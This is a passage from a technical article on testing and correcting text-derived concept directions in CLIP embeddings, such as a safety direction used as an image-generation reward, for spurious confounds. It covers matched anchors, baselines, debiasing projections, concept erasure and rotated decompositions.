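The easiest checks require only text. One is to write a second set of anchors in matched pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "a man asleep on a sofa" and "a man bleeding on a sofa". In the running example, a large set of perfectly matched pairs would give the direction $c$, which has a cosine of 0.8 with the original direction. A low cosine suggests that the original direction picked up something besides the concept, but it can also mean that one of the estimates is noisy, so the comparison needs enough pairs. Matching doesn't reveal features that accompany the concept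 in every pair. If all the unsafe versions mention blood, the direction may detect only blood.

Leaving out one anchor at a time shows whether the direction depends heavily on a single phrase, perhaps because CLIP reads it in an unexpected sense. With few anchors, however, dropping any of them moves the direction noticeably. In the earlier example with five anchors on one side and three on the other, dropping one of the three turns the direction by about 24 degrees even if nothing is wrong with that phrase. An anchor is therefore suspect only if dropping it moves the direction much more than dropping the others does. This test can't detect a spurious feature that the whole set shares, because the feature remains whichever anchor is dropped.

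Random anchor sets show how well a direction would do by chance. One can pool the anchors, split them at random into groups of the original sizes, and compute a direction from each split. If many of these directions separate labelled images as well as the real one does, the result is not evidence for the concept. Five and three anchors can be split in only 56 ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/56, or about 0.02. Sets of unrelated phrases don't have this limit, and they are a harder test than random vectors because differences between real phrases tend to follow the ways in which CLIP's embeddings vary. A direction dominated by a spurious feature can still beat all of these controls, because it responds consistently to that feature.

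Simple baselines can reveal when a direction does no better than an obvious shortcut. Baselines for text include the number of words, the presence of "no" or "not", and whether a phrase mentions a person. In Kadadekar's results for chatbot responses, length alone beat the safe prototype. Baselines for images include brightness, the amount of skin-coloured area, and the output of a person detector. If a person detector ranks the images as well as a "safety" direction does, the test hasn't shown that the direction measures anything more than the presence of people. The two could still rely on different features, so the next step is to compare them on images where their scores disagree.

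Breaking the direction $d$ down into words can reveal a theme that nobody thought to test. One can sort a large vocabulary by its inner product with $d$ and read both ends of the list, or apply SpLiCE to both $d$ and $-d$, since SpLiCE allows only positive weights. If "logo", "document" and "screenshot" top the list at the safe end, this would suggest that the direction partly measures the absence of a photographed scene. A sensible list is weaker evidence that the direction is free of spurious features, because images may still vary along it for reasons that the words don't capture.

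### Images that separate the concept from the confound

The most informative check uses images in which the concept and a suspected confound vary independently. If both are yes-or-no properties, this requires four groups of images, one for each combination. The table gives invented average scores along a safety direction, where higher means safer.

| | No people | People |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful scene | 0.07 | 0.01 |
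| Violent scene | 0.05 | -0.01 |

Violence lowers the score by 0.02 and the presence of people lowers it by 0.06, each regardless of the other. A peaceful street full of people therefore scores lower than an empty, bloodstained room. The direction could still look quite accurate on an ordinary collection in which most violent pictures show people and most peaceful ones don't.

Waterbirds is a test of this kind, and like any such test, it requires someone to suspect the confound first. Changing a single property of an existing image, as Dreyer and colleagues did with the colour red, gives a tighter comparison because everything else stays the same. But an edit can also change the embedding just by looking unnatural, so the comparison also needs a control in which an equally strong edit is made to something irrelevant.

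Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, make similar changes in the embedding instead of the picture. They erase sets of concepts and record whether an image classifier changes its answer. They look for the smallest sets whose erasure changes the answer, and the smallest sets that preserve it when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased. "Forest" alone was enough to preserve the answer for some correctly labelled pictures of deer, as was "harbour" for some pictures of ships. The same procedure, applied to a concept direction, would show whether an image still counts as unsafe after "person" is erased, though the result would depend on how cleanly the erasure works.

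### Projecting out a named feature

The usual way to remove a confound is to project it out. Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, encode prompts that describe the unwanted attribute, put the resulting vectors in the columns of a matrix $A$, and compute

$$P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top .$$

Multiplying an embedding by $P_0$ removes its component in the span of those vectors. The corrected version of a concept direction $d$ is $P_0 d$, scaled to length one. It is orthogonal to every vector in $A$.

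Each column of $A$ should be the difference between two embeddings, such as "a street with people" minus "an empty street", so that the average text embedding cancels out.

How much the projection helps depends on how well $A$ describes the confound. In the running example, let $a$ be an estimate of $f$ with cosine $\kappa$, whose error is unrelated to the concept. Projecting $a$ out of the contaminated direction gives a cosine with the concept of

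$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{0.64 + 0.36\,(1-\kappa^2)}} .$$

With $\kappa = 1$, the corrected direction matches the concept exactly. With $\kappa = 0.9$, its cosine with the concept is 0.95, and with $\kappa = 0.6$ it is only 0.86, up from 0.80 before the correction. In our example, an estimate from five anchors on one side and three on the other would have a $\kappa$ of about 0.6, so a few phrases may not be enough to remove a confound either.

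Chuang and colleagues recognised this problem and added a calibration step. They write pairs of prompts that name the same class but different values of the unwanted attribute, such as a waterbird on land and a waterbird on water. After the correction, the two should have the same embedding. Let $\sigma$ be a singular value of the matrix of differences between such prompts, and let $\lambda'$ set the strength of the calibration. The method multiplies the component along the corresponding direction by

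$$\frac{1}{1 + \lambda'\sigma^2}$$

before it applies $P_0$. If $\lambda'\sigma^2$ is 9, a tenth of that component remains. Calibration therefore suppresses the largest differences between paired prompts, including any that the original phrases in $A$ missed. It also suppresses part of the concept if the pairs are badly matched.

Projecting out a confound can make a direction less accurate even when the confound is measured perfectly. Suppose "blood" has a cosine of 0.6 with a correct direction for "violence", because violent scenes often contain blood. Projecting out blood leaves a direction whose cosine with violence is $\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$, so the correction causes an error as large as the one in the running example. This may be acceptable if the direction has to ignore surgery, but it would be a poor choice for a filter that is used mostly on street fights.

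*RoboShot*, introduced in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023), uses a language model to name the confounds. Given only a description of the task, the language model lists harmful concepts, which RoboShot projects out, and helpful ones, which it strengthens. This requires no labels and finds features that the user may not have considered. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting vectors are imperfect because each also contains parts of other concepts. In Zaazou and Thomas's comparison, RoboShot raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 58.0% on Waterbirds, and from 48.3% to 52.5% on a test of recognising men and women in stereotypical settings. Most of the dependence on the background seems to have remained.

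### Side effects of erasing a concept

Erasing one concept from an image embedding can change the scores for others. Suppose an image scores 0.2 for "person" and 0.1 for "indoors", and the two concept vectors have a cosine of 0.6. Projecting out "person" changes the score for "indoors" to $0.1 - 0.6 \times 0.2 = -0.02$.

Canizales and colleagues propose a version that keeps the other scores fixed. If $C$ contains the concept vectors as columns, $z$ is the embedding, and $t$ lists the desired scores, with zeros for the erased concepts, then

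$$r = z - C\,(C^\top C)^{+}(C^\top z - t)$$

is the closest embedding with those scores. (The plus sign denotes a pseudoinverse, which also works when some concept vectors are combinations of others.) In the example, the score for "indoors" stays at 0.1, but the embedding moves by 0.25 instead of 0.2. The more closely the concepts are related, the further it has to move, and the less the result resembles the embedding of a real picture. If one vector is an exact combination of others, there may be no embedding with the desired scores.

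Canizales and colleagues compared this method with two existing ones, SpLiCE and LEACE. SpLiCE loses information when it rebuilds an embedding, which can change a classifier's answer even when nothing is erased. For the two classifiers based on VGG19, an older image network, this happened so often that the researchers dropped SpLiCE. LEACE changes the embeddings as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from detecting a labelled concept. It requires labelled images, of which the researchers used 500, and it was too slow for some of their searches. Its guarantee is also stricter than many uses require, because it removes every linear trace of the label in the training sample, including traces that come from genuinely related concepts.

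Dreyer and colleagues took a gentler approach to the red tint in the melanoma task. They chose non-melanoma images in which the red component was strong and others in which it was weak, and took the difference between their means as a direction for redness. Because neither set contained melanomas, the diagnosis itself could not enter the direction. They then retrained the classifier on embeddings shifted by random amounts along this direction:

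$$x' = x + \alpha\,(p - 0.5)\,u_{\text{red}} ,$$

where $p$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiment. Adding red to the test images now lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6. Unlike a projection, this allows the classifier to keep using redness where it helps, for instance when the lesion itself is red. The cost is a training run with labelled images, which a direction built from phrases was supposed to avoid.

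### Keeping the concept's subspace

Another correction keeps only the part of an embedding that relates to the concept. In *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection*, Yun, Ha and colleagues (2025) write many prompts that vary one attribute, such as the kind of bird, and compute the difference between each pair of prompt embeddings. They then use principal component analysis to find the axes along which these differences vary most. They project image embeddings onto these axes to focus on the attribute, or remove the components along them to ignore it.

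Their Waterbirds test used only pictures of waterbirds on water as normal examples. The task was to flag landbirds, whatever the background, based on each picture's similarity to its nearest normal examples. Projecting the embeddings onto text-derived axes for kinds of bird raised the AUC from 82.3% to 95.6%, while removing the axes for backgrounds raised it only to 84.8%. A linear classifier trained on labelled pictures of both kinds of bird, with a biased mix of backgrounds, reached 91.0%.

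Removing an attribute is probably harder than focusing on one because a few dozen prompts can't list everything that varies between backgrounds. Yun and colleagues typically used 8 to 32 axes to focus on an attribute but 32 to 384 to ignore one. Removing 384 axes from a 512-dimensional space would discard three quarters of its dimensions. On coloured handwritten digits, where the confound was just a colour, removing it worked almost as well (97.4% AUC) as focusing on the digit (98.5%).

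For scoring, one could project a safety direction onto a subspace built from many pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, with people, places and styles varying independently of safety. This would remove parts of the direction unrelated to the differences within the pairs. It wouldn't remove a feature that also accompanies safety in the new prompts. It would also require writing far more prompts than the eight anchors, and the number of axes in the subspace would be another choice affecting the result.

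### Rotated decompositions

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, find candidate confounds in the images themselves. They start with a matrix $X$ of image embeddings, one per row, and approximate it with a singular value decomposition, $X \approx UDV^\top$. The resulting axes capture the main variation but often mix subjects. In their example, one of them combined screws with knitwear. Zhao and colleagues therefore rotate the axes:

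$$Z = UDR, \qquad Y = VR, \qquad X \approx ZY^\top .$$

The columns of $Y$ are the new concepts, and $Z$ records how strongly each image expresses them. The Varimax rotation $R$ maximises the variance of the squared entries in each column of $Z$. This pushes most entries towards zero and a few towards high values, so each concept tends to describe a small, coherent group of images.

They also test whether the embeddings have any shared structure. For the null, they apply a different random rotation to each image's coordinates, which preserves lengths but destroys any directions the images have in common. ImageNet embeddings differed clearly from this null, while embeddings of random noise images did not (p = 0.62 and 0.81 on the two statistics). The test guards against reading meaning into pure noise, but not against a background shared by thousands of photos, which is real structure and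 passes easily.

To find spurious concepts in Waterbirds, Zhao and colleagues matched each of 50 concepts with descriptions of birds on different backgrounds. If a concept's best-matching descriptions shared a background but named different birds, they counted it as a background concept and set its coefficients to zero. This raised CLIP ViT-B/32's worst-group accuracy from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding the images from all 50 concepts gave only 39.0%, so the gain came from removing the background concepts.

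The other two tests were less convincing. On CelebA, where the task was hair colour and the confound was glasses, worst-group accuracy rose only from 74.2% to 75.1%, and its gap to average accuracy widened slightly. On iWildCam, a set of camera-trap photos in 182 classes, accuracy tripled from 6.2% to 18.8%. But the average recall per class was still only 0.006, about the same as random guessing, so the higher accuracy may come from predicting a common class more often.

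The same decomposition applies to a text direction. Since the columns $y_k$ of $Y$ are orthonormal, $(d \cdot y_k)^2$ is the share of the direction's squared length that lies along concept $k$. A random direction in 512 dimensions would have about 10% of its squared length in 50 such concepts. If a safety direction had much more, and most of it lay along concepts for crowds and portraits, that would be a strong reason to suspect a confound. Removing those concepts takes one subtraction per concept, but the decomposition requires a large, varied set of images, and someone has to decide which concepts are spurious. The method also misses confounds that are rare in the sample or don't correspond to a straight line in the space.

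### Rival readings of a safety direction

The direction that Kumar and colleagues used in SafeDiffusion-R1 is a good candidate for these checks. None of its five safe phrases describes a scene, while its three unsafe phrases are all about sex and nudity. The two sets therefore differ in several ways besides safety:

- **People.** The unsafe phrases describe or imply human bodies, and the safe ones don't. The direction may partly mean "no person".
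- **Wording.** Four of the five safe phrases contain "image" or "photo" and could caption almost any picture. Such texts may lie closer to the average text embedding, so the direction may partly mean "generic wording". Images would then score higher for being ordinary.
- **Negation.** One safe phrase is "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons". If CLIP largely ignores "no", this phrase moves the safe mean towards gore and weapons, which the unsafe phrases don't mention.
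- **Two senses.** The phrase "a safe" also names a strongbox.

These readings are untested, and some published results are evidence against the most extreme versions. NudeNet still detected feet, bellies and armpits in the trained model's pictures, so training didn't remove all people. The rate of violent pictures also fell, which would be odd if the direction rewarded gore. But neither result shows what the direction measures, because the reward also included a match with the prompt, and training could have changed the pictures for other reasons.

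Test images could distinguish between these readings without any training. The table shows what each reading, if it were the whole explanation, predicts for the safety score.

| Images | Intended meaning: safe | "No person" | "No naked body" | "Ordinary picture" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothed crowds on a street | High | Low | High | High |
| Nude marble statues | High | High | Low | Unclear |
| Medical drawings of the body | High | Unclear | Low | Low |
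| Clothed people in a knife fight | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Bloodstained empty rooms | Low | High | High | Low |
| Unusual machines, no people | High | High | High | Low |
| Tidy empty rooms | High | High | High | High |

Photos of crowds are the clearest test of whether the direction measures the absence of people, especially when compared with photos of the same streets when empty. Bloodstained rooms test whether it measures safety or only the absence of people or nudity, and unusual machines test whether it measures safety or ordinariness. Statues and medical drawings are harder to interpret because CLIP may encode a statue as a person, and some users would want a filter to block them. One should decide how to label each group before looking at the scores.

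The scores have to come from HPSv2, the encoder that supplied the reward, because a direction built from the same phrases in OpenAI's CLIP could behave differently. About 100 images per group would probably be enough. If scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference between two group means has a standard error of $0.03\sqrt{2/100}$, or about 0.004, so a difference of 0.01 would be detectable. Each group should include several styles, since otherwise the statues might differ from the crowds mainly in being grey. Directions built from random phrases provide the null distribution, and a person detector and a nudity detector serve as baselines.

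The readings can also each be partly true. A regression of the score on four labels (harmful, contains a person, shows a naked body, unusual) would estimate the size of each effect. If the direction measures safety, the "harmful" label should still have a large effect after controlling for the other three. Much of the evidence for that effect would come from the bloodstained rooms and knife fights, because ordinary explicit photos are harmful, contain people and show naked bodies all at once.

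If people had a large effect, it would be better to try rewriting the anchors before projecting out "person". Sexual content nearly always involves people, so the projection could remove part of what the direction needs to detect. Matched anchors such as "a clothed couple on a sofa" and "a naked couple on a sofa" keep people on both sides, and similar pairs could cover violence and self-harm. The new direction would need testing on the same images, because matched wording can't remove associations the encoder learned from its training data.
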